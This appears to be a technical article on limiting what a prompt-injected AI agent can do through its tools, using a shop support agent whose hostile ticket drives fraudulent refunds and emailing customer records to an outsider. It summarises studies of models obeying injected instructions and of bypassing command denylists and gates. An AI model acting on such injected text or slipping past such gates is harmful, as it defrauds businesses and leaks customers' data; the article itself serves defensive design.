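# Controlling which tool calls a manipulated language model can make: allowlists, grants, provider claims, argument checks and spending limits

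## How a manipulated model comes to act through its tools

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model uses external tools, such as a mailbox search, a database or a payment service, to work on a task for a person. The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and the values to pass to it (the arguments). Ordinary software then runs or refuses the request. An agent's catalogue is the set of tools it can call.

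In a prompt injection attack, text that reaches the model makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, traces the problem to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile text. In an indirect injection, the system retrieves it from a web page, a document or a tool's output. In the brief's example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions that lead the recipient's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. Prompt injection is older than agents, but a manipulated chatbot could mostly just give bad answers, while a manipulated agent can take actions such as sending email.

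Developers can train a model to resist such text, and filters can catch some of it. A gate is a different kind of control. It is software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call before it runs, using rules that no text in the model's input can change. Following a piece of hostile text from when the model reads it to when money moves helps show what a gate has to check.

### The agent loop

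Take a support agent for an online shop. It has four tools: `search_tickets` finds messages from customers, `read_order` returns the record of an order, `issue_refund` sends money back to a buyer, and `send_email` sends a message to any address. A session runs like this:

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles the model's input: the shop's standing instructions, the request of the employee who started the session, and a description of each tool with the arguments it takes.
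2. The model produces a tool call, for instance `search_tickets` with today's date.
3. The harness reads the call, finds the function with that name and runs it.
4. The harness appends the result to the model's input as text, and the model runs again on the longer input.

The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer instead of a call.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which presents a harness for coding agents, writes the model's output as a pair (t, a), where t is a tool name and a is its concrete arguments. It calls this pair a proposal, and at this point the harness has not yet run the call. If c is the model's input at some step and o is the result of running (t, a), then the next input is c with (t, a) and o added at the end. The model's next call depends on all of that input, including o.

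A customer wrote the ticket, but the model receives it as the output of `search_tickets`, in the same stream of text as the shop's own instructions. If the ticket contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may act on it. *ToolFence* (2026), another design for checking tool calls, defines injection as the model treating text supplied as data for the task as a reason to change its next tool calls or their arguments. The attacker only needs to write something that the agent will read. *ToolFence* lists web pages, retrieved documents, files and tool descriptions among the places where hostile text can enter.

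An attacker can try to make the agent add a call unrelated to its task, or change a value in a call it was going to make anyway. The test environment built to compare defences in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) includes both kinds of attack. A changed value is harder to spot afterwards. For example, the log of a session about a refund would show a refund, with only the amount or the order number wrong.

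The author of the ticket has no key to the shop's payment account and could never call `issue_refund` directly. The harness holds that key and uses it whenever it runs the call. The payment company therefore receives an authenticated request from the shop, with nothing in it to show that a ticket prompted the refund. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, note that the component that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. On their account, the right person must have authorised this specific action for this task, and the agent's valid credential does little to show that.

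### Seeing a tool, requesting it and being entitled to run it

Three separate questions about a tool call are easy to confuse: whether the tool is described in the model's input, whether the model emits the call, and whether the shop is entitled to carry it out under its own rules and the customer's rights. A model can call a tool that nobody described to it, by guessing the name or copying it from injected text, and a harness that doesn't check which tools were offered will run the call if the function still exists. The support agent needs `issue_refund` in its catalogue for the refunds that customers are owed, but not every refund it requests is proper.

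Common software for building agents doesn't check by default whether a particular tool call is authorized. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public source code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two widely used agent frameworks, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools or actions an agent gets, but none of them, by default, checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses calls that violate it. The frameworks only provide checks on the format of those values. A schema can require the destination account to be a string of characters, but it can't establish whether the account belongs to the merchant or to a thief.

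To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic scripted a model output that proposed changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and passed it to LangChain's normal code for running tools, with a mock payment system behind it. The code applied the change. A gate with a list of verified accounts refused the same call before the tool ran. Because the model's output was scripted, the experiment tests what a framework does with a bad call, not how often a model produces one. It also covers only public code (Stripe may check more on its own servers). Mellafe Zuvic presents the result as a design that leaves the check to whoever builds the agent, not as a security bug in the three products.

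A sandbox restricts which files the agent's own process can open, which programs it can start and which network addresses it can reach. This helps when a tool call runs a command inside the sandbox, but `issue_refund` moves money outside it. The process sends a message to a host program or to the payment company, which makes the transfer on its own machines and with its own rights. The sandbox has to let this message out for the tool to work, and an ordinary network rule does not distinguish a 90-dollar refund from a 9,000-dollar one. A process with no disk access and a single permitted network address could therefore still drain the refund account.

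The same weakness existed half a century ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, discusses a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with this memory check switched off. Anderson argued that the operating system, while it works on behalf of a user's program, is in effect an extension of that user. A payment service that carries out an agent's call is in much the same position.

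### The confused deputy

In computer security, this situation is called a confused deputy, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) in a directory called SYSX. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the company had given it permission to write to that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

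Hardy explains that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which to use for a given write. He finds a problem with each obvious repair. Checking for the billing file's name would leave the directory's other sensitive files unprotected, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. The rules for opening a file had by then grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors", and each new clause either opened a security hole or broke a working program.

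In the support agent, the customer corresponds to the compiler's user, the order number to the file name, and the shop's payment key to the compiler's licence. The agent's position is somewhat worse because the ticket may determine the model's whole choice of action, whereas the compiler took only a file name from its user.

Ambient authority makes such incidents possible. A program with ambient authority names an object and an operation, and the system grants permission based on which program made the request. The name carries no permission of its own, so anyone who can influence which object the program names can direct how its permission is used. (Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single unforgeable token that identifies a resource and conveys the right to use it.) A browser agent that works in its user's logged-in session has ambient authority over everything the user can click. *The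 Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studies how text injected into a page leads browser agents to authorise access not mentioned in the task. The paper's gate adds a task-specific list of permitted approvals at one point in the service, but leaves the ambient authority in place.

Least privilege limits what a manipulated model can be made to do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among its design principles, and the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* condense it to operating with the "minimal set of powers needed to get the job done". An agent without `issue_refund` can't pay out a fraudulent refund, whatever is written in the ticket. But least privilege can't remove a dangerous power that the job requires. If the shop wants to give some refunds, somebody has to decide about each one.

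A reference monitor makes that decision. Anderson's report describes it as a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user or program may do. Nobody must be able to tamper with it, the system must invoke it for every reference, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Saltzer and Schroeder explain why it must be small. A flaw that opens an unwanted access path doesn't show up in normal use, because normal users don't try improper paths, so somebody has to find it by reading the code line by line.

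A gate is a reference monitor for tool calls, and Anderson's requirements apply to it with little change. If one tool bypasses the gate, its code becomes part of the security mechanism and needs the same scrutiny. Protection from tampering must also cover the data the gate consults. Mellafe Zuvic insists that approved accounts, spending ceilings and similar entries must never derive from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even when staff prepare them offline. Suppose the shop had a model read old tickets and draft the list of approved payout accounts. An attacker could then get his own account onto the list months before he needed it. If the model can't influence the list, an injected ticket can change the account the model proposes but not the approved accounts the gate checks it against.

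### Assuming that the model obeys the attacker

Anderson's panel designed against a malicious user with legitimate access to the machine. The corresponding design assumption for agents is that a manipulated model requests whatever the attacker wants, so security must not depend on its refusing. The strongest attacker in the tests of Aljumaily and colleagues is such a model, which obeys with probability 1 and tries every variant of every attack in a library. *ToolFence* also assumes no resistance from the model and trusts only the software between the proposed call and the tool. One advantage of this assumption is that the cause of a bad call doesn't matter. Somebody may have planted a backdoor in the model's weights before the shop installed it, but as Mellafe Zuvic points out, the gate can't distinguish the resulting call from one caused by a ticket.

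Some models resist manipulation quite well. Mellafe Zuvic reports results for 27 models in tests that presented the attacker's action as necessary to the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action in 19 percent of trials on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind a company might pick for a busy support desk, averaged 60 percent, and GPT-4o mini attempted it every time. These averages come without confidence intervals. *aiAuthZ* (2026) found that refusals varied across 15 models and were no better in the more expensive ones. The two results disagree about whether more expensive models resist better, and neither gives a shop much reason to trust a model because it costs more.

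*The Agent Clicks Approve* allows a more direct comparison because it applied the same rule both as an instruction to the model and as a gate. In one control test, which required comparing the task with the page, the instruction worked for GPT-5.5 but failed for Claude Haiku 4.5. With the gate in place, neither model completed an approval.

The best evidence for the objection comes from Aljumaily and colleagues themselves, who tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, against injected instructions. A warning in the prompt lowered the rate at which the models obeyed those instructions from 67 to 65 percent in the smaller model and from 86 to 55 percent in the larger. Marking the untrusted text and adding a detector lowered it to 12 percent in the smaller model and 0 in the larger. The zero contradicts the assumption in their simulations that persistent attacks wear such defences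 down. But the attacks in these runs were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knows the defence can adapt. The same paper cites Nasr and colleagues, who got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although attack success against most of them had originally been reported as near zero.

The evidence on how well models resist manipulation is mixed, and it will change with each new model. The design assumption makes it unnecessary to settle the question, because a gate that holds against a fully obedient model also holds against one that resists and so sends it fewer bad calls. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using both kinds of control because fixed rules alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness. That is compatible with the assumption as long as nobody loosens the gate because the detector has performed well recently. The type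 of check the gate uses still matters. In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, a plain list of permitted tools let through 27 of 33 attack variants, while their strictest monitor let through one.

Even a gate that works perfectly on tool calls doesn't control the text that the model writes to people. *The Agent Clicks Approve* found that an agent's final answer can pass the injection on to the user. If the gate stops the agent from pressing a button, the agent's summary can still advise the user to press it, and the user may then do so.

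*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that measures how agents and their defences fare against prompt injection, using 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the agents work in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments with hostile text in places such as email bodies, and code then checks the environment's state to see whether the attacker's action took place.

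### A hostile ticket

Suppose a customer has one order, for 90 dollars. The goods arrived in good condition and the shop owes the customer nothing. The customer writes a ticket that starts with a complaint about slow delivery, followed by several lines made to look like a notice from the shop's management. An employee asks the support agent to work through the day's tickets. The agent calls `search_tickets`, which puts the ticket's text into the model's input. The model, which we assume does what the text asks, emits four calls during the session.

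| Call | Tool | What the call requests | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `issue_refund` | 9,000 dollars on the sender's own order | The order cost 90 dollars |
| B | `issue_refund` | A refund of another customer's order | The sender has no claim to that order |
| C | `issue_refund` | The full 90 dollars on the sender's own order | The sender is not entitled to a refund |
| D | `send_email` | Customer records, sent to an outside address | The recipient has no right to the data |

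All four calls name a tool in the agent's catalogue and have arguments of the correct form, so a harness that checks only those two things runs them all. To refuse A, the gate needs the price of the order. To refuse B, it needs to check whose ticket the agent is handling, which the call doesn't show. C is harder to catch because it has the right customer, order and amount, and differs from a legitimate refund only in a fact that the shop may not have recorded. D involves no money, so a cap on refunds won't stop it, and the agent may have collected the records through proper uses of `read_order`.

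Before any such call runs, a gate has to answer five questions about it:

1. Is the tool on the list of tools that this agent may call?
2. Who granted the agent authority for this operation on this resource?
3. Is the tool what its provider claims it to be?
4. Are the arguments acceptable, in their form, in their meaning and for the person on whose behalf the agent is acting?
5. Does the call stay within the limits on money, number and rate?

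## Deciding which tools the agent can call at all

A gate's simplest check compares the name in a tool call with an allowlist, a closed list of permitted tools. Such a gate refuses by default. Any tool that nobody put on the list fails the check, including tools that nobody thought about. A developer can draw up and enforce the list in five steps:

1. Make an inventory of every tool the agent can reach.
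2. Sort the tools by their effect: read, write, send, pay, delete or execute code.
3. Remove every tool that the job does not need.
4. Refuse every call to a tool that is not on the remaining list.
5. Enforce the list both when the harness describes tools to the model and when it dispatches a call, which means handing it to the function that carries it out.

The inventory tends to be longer than the developer expects, because tools come in bundles. Many come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a server offer a set of tools to any agent that connects to it. Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, describe a commercial gateway that their company, Arcade, runs between agents and such tools. Its public catalogue holds about 8,200 tools, and the median customer sets up a gateway with 30 of them. One person can review 30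 tools, but a refund desk needs far fewer.

Sorting tools by effect requires reading what each one does, because names mislead. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) sorted the 69 tools of the AgentDojo benchmark by hand. Of these, 44 only read the user's own data, 24 write or act on the outside world, and one fetches a web page. The web page tool looks like a reading tool, but the address it requests can carry data out to whoever runs the site. When Shavit replayed recorded attacks, exempting the 44 reading tools from a set of checks left attack success at 2.0 percent, counted at the first harmful step. Exempting the web page tool as well raised it to 5.8 percent.

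Tools that write files need the same suspicion. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a post by the company's AI red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses), points out that an attacker who can write to certain configuration files gets code executed as soon as another program runs those files. A file-writing tool therefore belongs under "execute code" unless the operating system confines it to a harmless folder. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) sensibly assigns a tool on the border between two risk levels to the higher one, because a label that is too high only adds a check, while one that is too low can expose a dangerous tool.

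Suppose the shop's developer began by connecting ready-made servers for tickets, orders, payments and email, plus a few utilities. After the third step, only the support agent's four tools remain.

| Tool on offer | Effect | Does the job need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_tickets` | Read | Yes | Keep |
| `read_order` | Read | Yes | Keep |
| `issue_refund` | Pay | Yes | Keep |
| `send_email` | Send | Yes | Keep |
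| `fetch_url` | Read and send | No | Remove |
| `change_payout_account` | Pay | No | Remove |
| `delete_order` | Delete | No | Remove |
| `run_sql` | Read, write and delete | Only to look up orders | Remove, since `read_order` does this |
| `run_command` | Execute code | No | Remove |

Removing `change_payout_account` from the agent's tools would have stopped the attack that Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated, even without a list of verified accounts. The agent can do its job without that tool, so the shop gives up nothing by removing it.

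### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

If the harness leaves a tool's description out of the model's input, the model is less likely to call the tool but can still guess its name. If an employee withdraws a tool halfway through a session, its description may still be in the earlier part of the input. The check at dispatch handles both cases by comparing each call with the current allowlist.

Iyer and Babu's method hides tools from the model. They say their guarantee holds only if the serving software blocks calls to every hidden tool, including those made with a guessed name or a malformed request.

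Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes both kinds of enforcement. A rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's input, while a rule that denies only some uses of a tool leaves it visible and blocks matching calls when the model attempts them. Claude Code itself enforces these rules, regardless of the model's instructions. Developers can also add hooks, their own small programs that check each call. According to Anthropic's guide to its agent software kit, deny rules still apply to calls that a hook approves.

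Hiding tools does not help in one increasingly common design. Arcade's definitions for 8,200 tools would exceed the input limit of every model that Partee and colleagues evaluated, so their system shows the model a few general tools. The model describes its task to one of them, receives the definitions of suitable tools, and then calls another, `UseTool`, with the name of the tool it has chosen. A gate that checked only the name `UseTool` would approve every such call, whichever tool the model had chosen. Arcade therefore applies the customer's allowlist both before it searches for suitable tools and when `UseTool` executes a call.

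AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, lists two related mistakes. In one, the company gives an agent a limited scope but leaves the agent's own reasoning to enforce it. In the other, the company keeps its register of approved tools as a static document, and agents go on finding and calling tools that nobody has reviewed. AWS recommends a gateway that denies by default and evaluates every call outside the model. (It sells one, but the advice doesn't depend on the product.)

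Hiding tools is still a worthwhile addition to the gate. Shorter lists use fewer tokens, because the harness usually resends every description on each turn, and a model that doesn't see a tool wastes fewer steps on calls that the gate will refuse.

### A whole server, one tool or one operation

An entry on the allowlist can cover everything a server offers, a single tool, or one operation of a tool. Claude Code, for example, accepts a rule for all the tools of a named MCP server or for just one of them. A server-wide entry is convenient, but it also covers any tool the provider adds later, even if nobody at the shop has looked at it. Partee and colleagues note that Arcade's catalogue can change daily.

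A name pattern, such as every tool on one server that starts with `get_`, has a smaller version of the same problem. The provider picks the names, so the shop is relying on a provider claim that these tools only read data. Claude Code is stricter about allow patterns than deny patterns. An allow rule must name the server before any wildcard, or Claude Code ignores it, whereas a single deny rule can cover every MCP server. The stricter treatment is useful because an overly broad allow rule can lose the shop money, which is worse than the inconvenience of an overly broad deny rule.

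Permitting whole tools works well if each tool does one thing, but many tools do several. Suppose the order system came with one tool, `manage_order`, whose `action` argument can be "read", "cancel" or "refund". A list that permits `manage_order` permits all three actions. The shop can split the tool into three, or have the gate check the `action` argument and permit only some values.

Splitting the tool is more reliable, as the limits of argument rules in Claude Code show. A rule there can deny calls in which an argument has a given value, but it doesn't match calls that omit the argument. Because it compares literal text, it also misses other accepted names for the same value. Anthropic doesn't offer these rules for permitting calls, reasoning that one acceptable value doesn't establish that the whole call is safe. If the shop can't split `manage_order`, its gate should list the permitted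 actions and refuse any call with a different action or none.

### Shells, web clients and database queries

Even a short allowlist can give an agent broad powers if it includes a general-purpose tool. A shell tool runs text as a command, so allowing it lets the agent run every program on the machine that its account may run. A general HTTP client can send data to any web address the network allows. A free-form SQL tool accepts any database query, including one that looks up an order, changes a price or deletes a table. The argument determines what each of these tools does, so a gate that checks only tool names can't distinguish harmless calls from harmful ones.

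The remedy is to write narrow tools in which the program fixes everything that doesn't need to change between calls. `read_order` takes only an order number. The developer writes its query in advance, and the database treats the number as a value, never as part of the query's text. The tool's database login can read the orders table but not change it. Instead of a web client, the agent could have a `track_parcel` tool that takes a parcel number and contacts one courier, whose address is in the code.

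However, a tool with a narrow name can still do more than the name suggests. NVIDIA gives the example of commands that run a project's tests or install a software package. Both are routine, and a model asked to review commands tends to accept them. But they execute code from the project or the package, so an attacker who can influence that code can run anything once the agent is allowed to run the tests. A reviewer therefore has to check whether another program will treat anything the tool takes in as instructions.

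Narrow tools also take more work to build. NVIDIA observes that developers like shells because one tool covers many routine tasks without a separate function for each. A support desk needs only a handful of functions, so the shop has little reason to give its agent a shell. A coding agent may need hundreds of different commands in a week, and its developers usually keep the shell. NVIDIA recommends a strict allowlist of commands, an isolated environment and tight control of outgoing network connections for that case.

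This advice comes from six months in which the red team attacked a range of agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. In the agents it managed to exploit, it typically saw the same four failures:

- **No access control.** Several agents held the credentials of individual users but answered anyone authorised on the internal network.
- **Arbitrary code execution.** The agent's tools let an attacker run code of his choice, and in some cases the testers only had to ask the agent to write and run a script.
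- **No limits on outgoing connections.** The testers could send data out and connect directly to the machine. Where such limits existed, they had to work through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable.
- **Secrets in plain text.** The agents could read passwords and access keys, and even with the network closed the testers got some of them to repeat these in the chat.

NVIDIA gives no counts, so we can't tell from the post how common each failure is. Only code execution depends on which tools are on the list. The other three failures affect who can misuse a listed tool and how much damage results, so a shop with a perfect list of four tools could still have all three.

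### Command lists for coding agents

Since coding agents keep access to the shell, their makers try to control which commands they run. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. A denylist names commands that must never run, an allowlist names commands that may run without approval, and everything else goes to the user, or sometimes to another model, for a decision. The denylist takes precedence. It also provides most of the protection, because users approve 93 percent of the requests put to them, according to a figure the paper cites.

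Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from public projects, with 13,332 rules in total, and tested whether commands missing from each list could do what it was meant to prevent. A language model proposed such commands, and a program ran them in a sandbox and compared the files before and after. Two commands counted as the same operation if they left the system in the same state. Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists failed to fully block the operations they targeted. The study inferred what each list's author meant to block from the commands on it, which leaves some room for dispute. It also covered only seven kinds of file operation and no network access, so it didn't count other gaps.

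Chen and Lin confirmed two causes of incomplete denylists. People who write the lists overlook lesser-known commands, and they deliberately leave out commands with many uses because the agent needs them for legitimate work. Completing a list took 217 additional commands on average. More effort wouldn't fix the method, because adding all those commands would ban useful programs, and the list's writer would have to repeat the work whenever someone installs new software.

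With an allowlist, a forgotten command causes a refusal or a question to the user instead of a breach. But in a recurring class of published flaws, the list permits a program that seems harmless but has an option that does more than the list's author expected, so an attacker can do damage using only permitted programs. A program for searching files may have an option that deletes what it finds, and a program for displaying text may be able to start another program. Claude Code now makes exceptions for certain programs of this kind, so that a general permission doesn't cover their dangerous options, and it asks the user when it can't fully parse a command. These exceptions are a denylist inside the allowlist, so somebody has to think of each one.

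The text of a command also doesn't reliably show what will happen when it runs. *ParseGap* (2026), a study of eight coding agents, found that all of them hand the approved text to a system shell, which interprets it again by its own rules. Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile", and warns that a rule denying a command isn't a security boundary around the program, since the same program can be started in other ways. Lecture slides on agent permissions from UT Austin similarly say that such patterns guard against accidents, and that rules about tool calls don't govern the processes a call starts. A developer who has to keep a shell should use an allowlist of commands to reduce mistakes and interruptions, and rely on isolation to contain an attack.

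### Choosing the tools before reading any data

A fixed list has to include the tools for every task the agent does, but any single task needs fewer. If an employee asks the support agent only to summarise the day's complaints, `search_tickets` is enough. The harness can restrict the agent to that tool before the agent opens a ticket, and so before any hostile text reaches the model.

*AgentDojo* tested this idea in 2024 under the name "tool filter". A model read the user's request, chose the tools the task required, and gave up the rest before seeing any untrusted data. With GPT-4o as the agent, the filter reduced attack success to 7.5 percent, from 47.7 percent without a defence (300 of 629 runs, by Shavit's count from the published logs). The filter did well because many of the benchmark's tasks only require reading, while the attacker's goal requires writing or sending.

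In 17 percent of the test cases, though, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. The filter can't prevent these attacks, and an agent that obeyed every injected instruction could carry out all of them. The measured attack success rate was lower than 17 percent, so some attacks failed only because the model didn't obey the injected instructions or didn't finish carrying them out. *AgentDojo* describes two other weaknesses. The tools for some tasks can't be chosen in advance, because the result of one call determines which tool is needed next. And if the user gives an agent several tasks without clearing its context, an injected instruction can tell it to wait for a task that makes the tools for the attack available.

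In later measurements, the filter consistently lowers attack success, but its effect on task completion varies. Shavit rescored the original logs on 76 of the 97 tasks and found 6.5 percent attack success, against 45.7 percent without a defence. When nobody attacked, agents with the filter completed 69.7 percent of tasks, about the same as without it. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports 0.79 percent attack success for the tool filter on the same benchmark, but the agent completed the user's task in only 18.80 percent of attacked runs. Picking fewer tools would lower both numbers, and how many the filter picks depends on its model and prompt. Shavit's own allowlist, also written by a model for each task, would have blocked 16.2 percent of harmless tasks.

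The attack success rates from these experiments are now mostly of historical interest. When Shavit ran the same attack against GPT-5.2 without any defence, the model followed the injected instruction in 0 of 20 runs. That trial was small and used a well-known attack text, so it provides little evidence about new attacks. The 17 percent figure is more durable because it depends on the benchmark's tasks and tools, not on how susceptible a model is to injected instructions.

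### Showing a dangerous tool only when it is needed and authorised

Risk-aware causal gating, the method that Iyer and Babu propose, repeats the choice of tools at every step. The system keeps a record of the facts established so far, such as "email read" or "recipient confirmed", and a task is complete when the record contains all the facts in its goal. Each tool comes with a declaration of the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its cost, its risk level (low, medium or high), and, for risky tools, the facts that count as authorisation. At each step the gate does the following:

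1. It searches for the sequence of tools that leads from the current facts to the goal with the lowest score.
2. It takes the tools that could run next in that sequence.
3. It removes any medium-risk or high-risk tool whose authorising facts are not yet in the record.
4. If nothing remains, it offers the lowest-risk tool that can establish a missing authorisation. If no trusted tool can do so, it asks for a person to intervene.

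The score of a sequence is the sum of its tools' costs plus λ times the sum of their risk penalties. The penalties are 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high risk, and the operator sets λ. If every step has a cost of 1, a sequence of six low-risk steps scores 6, and a single high-risk step scores 1 + 4λ. The gate selects the sequence with the lower score, which is the safe one when λ exceeds 5/4. If λ is too small, the gate selects the high-risk step and then hides its tool because its use isn't authorised, which leaves the agent stuck. At λ = 0.5, this happened in half of the test tasks that needed an authorised action, and at λ = 2 it happened in none.

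In the paper's example, a user wants an agent to summarise an email. No path to that goal includes sending a message, so `send_email` never becomes available, whatever the email contains. If the user wants to reply, `send_email` becomes available only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

Iyer and Babu built a simulated environment with 100 tools and 80 tasks designed to encourage the use of a dangerous tool. They attacked each task with three wordings of an injected instruction. The agent was a simple program that follows the injected instruction whenever the tool it requires is available.

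| Tools available at each step | Average number of medium-risk and high-risk tools | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those that could run at this point | 1.51 | 75% |
| Those next on the shortest path to the goal | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-aware causal gating (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% |

Selecting tools by relevance removed about nine tenths of the dangerous ones but stopped no attacks. The tool the attacker wanted also looked relevant, so it stayed on the list.

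The zero in the last row is nearly guaranteed by the design, since an agent can't call a tool that isn't callable. The 25 percent above it equals the share of tasks, 20 of 80, into which the researchers built a dangerous shortcut. Seven commercial models produced the same two figures, which suggests that the software works as intended but doesn't show how often real tasks contain such shortcuts. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that they wrote the tasks, risk levels and attacks themselves and have not yet tested the method on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo.

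The method's main assumption is that hostile text can't create an authorising fact. When Iyer and Babu let injected text write such facts into the record, attack success went back up to 25 percent. The same researchers show in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (2026) that attackers can also get around the method by forging declarations about what a tool does.

In Iyer and Babu's test environment, reading an email also establishes that its recipient is confirmed, based on verified data about the message rather than its text. This would be a bad model for the shop's support desk, where the attacker is a customer with a genuine address. The shop would do better to let only an employee's decision establish the fact "refund approved". `issue_refund` would then be unavailable while the agent reads tickets. Once the employee approves one refund, however, the model can call the tool with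 any arguments, and Iyer and Babu say their method doesn't prevent wrong arguments to an authorised tool.

### The four calls against the list

Suppose the shop uses the plain list of four tools and enforces it at dispatch. The shop keeps the general `send_email` because the agent also writes to couriers and suppliers. If the hostile ticket led the agent to try to set a new payout account, delete an order or run a shell command, the gate would refuse the call. But calls A to D use only `issue_refund` and `send_email`, which the job needs, so all four pass. Most attack variants also passed such a list in the tests by Aljumaily and colleagues.

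Removing `issue_refund` would stop calls A, B and C, but it would also remove most of the benefit of having the agent. Narrower tools would help a little. A `reply_to_ticket` tool with no recipient argument would prevent D from reaching an outside address, but the attacker wrote the ticket, so he could have the records sent to himself as the reply. A refund tool with no amount argument, which always returns the price paid, would stop call A from refunding 9,000 dollars, but it would also rule out partial refunds. Calls B and C would still go through, because each can be an ordinary refund of a real order at its real price.

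## Granting authority to the agent: identities, credentials and expiry

The allowlist records which tools the agent may call, but not whose orders it may refund. A grant is a recorded decision that gives an agent authority over stated resources and operations. The gate, or the service behind the tool, can look it up when a call arrives. An employee who tells the agent to "work through today's tickets" has given it a goal, but hasn't said which orders it may refund or until when. Surapani and colleagues point out that the model infers these limits if nobody writes them down, and they recommend a structured record that software can check.

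A complete grant has eight entries:

| Entry | What it records | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | Who gave the authority | Injected text can pass for a decision by the shop |
| Agent | Which agent may use it | Any program that obtains the grant can use it |
| User | For whom the agent is acting | The service can't apply that person's limits |
| Resource | Which orders, files or accounts it covers | The agent can refund anybody's order |
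| Operations | What the agent may do with them | Permission to read an order also permits a refund |
| Expiry | When it ends | The grant still works after the job is done |
| Uses | How many calls it allows | The agent can repeat a refund that somebody approved once |
| Passing on | Whether another agent may receive it, and how much of it | A helper gets more authority than its subtask needs |

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the software that runs agents and carries out their calls, in which each capability records the resource, the rights, the issuer, the holder and the earlier grants from which it derives. A capability can also have an expiry date and a set number of uses. Its effect is "allow", "ask" or "deny", and a denial overrides a permission.

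### Whose identity the agent uses

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to use the employee's login. The refund system then can't distinguish the agent from the employee, so the agent can do everything the employee can, including things no ticket calls for, such as changing prices. The log records the agent's refunds under the employee's name. To stop the agent, the shop has to lock the employee out too.

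Alternatively, the shop can give the agent its own identity, with its own rights and an accountable owner. Surapani and colleagues propose four states for such an identity (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that the shop can switch an agent off without deleting the record of what it did. But when the agent uses its own identity, a request to the refund system no longer identifies the employee behind it. A trainee who isn't allowed to issue refunds could ask the agent to issue one. This is the confused deputy problem again, with an employee using the agent's authority.

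The better arrangement is to send both the agent's and the user's identities with each request and permit only what both may do. Suppose the agent may refund up to 200 dollars, and a senior employee may refund up to 1,000 dollars and change prices. In that employee's session, the agent can refund up to 200 dollars but can't change prices. In the session of a trainee who may not issue refunds, the agent can't issue them either. OAuth, the usual family of standards for delegated access on the web, has an extension called token exchange for acting on a user's behalf across several services.

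Call B, the refund of another customer's order, would still go through, because both the agent and the employee are allowed to refund any customer's order. The grant must therefore also identify the customer who wrote the ticket.

### What a delegated token contains

In OAuth, an authorization server issues a token after asking the user for permission where necessary. A client, here the agent's harness, sends the token with each request, and the service that receives it checks it. The current rules for agents that use the Model Context Protocol are in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026. They build on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards. Four properties of a token matter most:

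- the issuer, which is the authorization server that created it
- the audience, which is the service it is meant for
- the scope, which is the set of operations it permits, such as `files:read`
- the expiry time

Suppose the shop's refund tool runs on such a server. The harness obtains and uses a token as follows:

1. It sends a request without a token. The refund server refuses it with error code 401 and indicates where to find its authorization server and which scope the request needs.
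2. The harness records the identifier of that authorization server and sends the employee there, naming the refund server as the intended audience.
3. The employee approves, and the authorization server returns a temporary code together with its own identifier. The harness compares this identifier with the one it recorded and rejects the response if they differ.
4. The harness exchanges the code for a token, naming the refund server again.
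5. It sends the token with every request, and the refund server validates it every time.

The refund server must check that the token is valid and unexpired, and that the authorization server issued it specifically for the refund server. If any check fails, the refund server returns a 401 error. If the token passes but its scope doesn't cover the operation, the refund server returns a 403.

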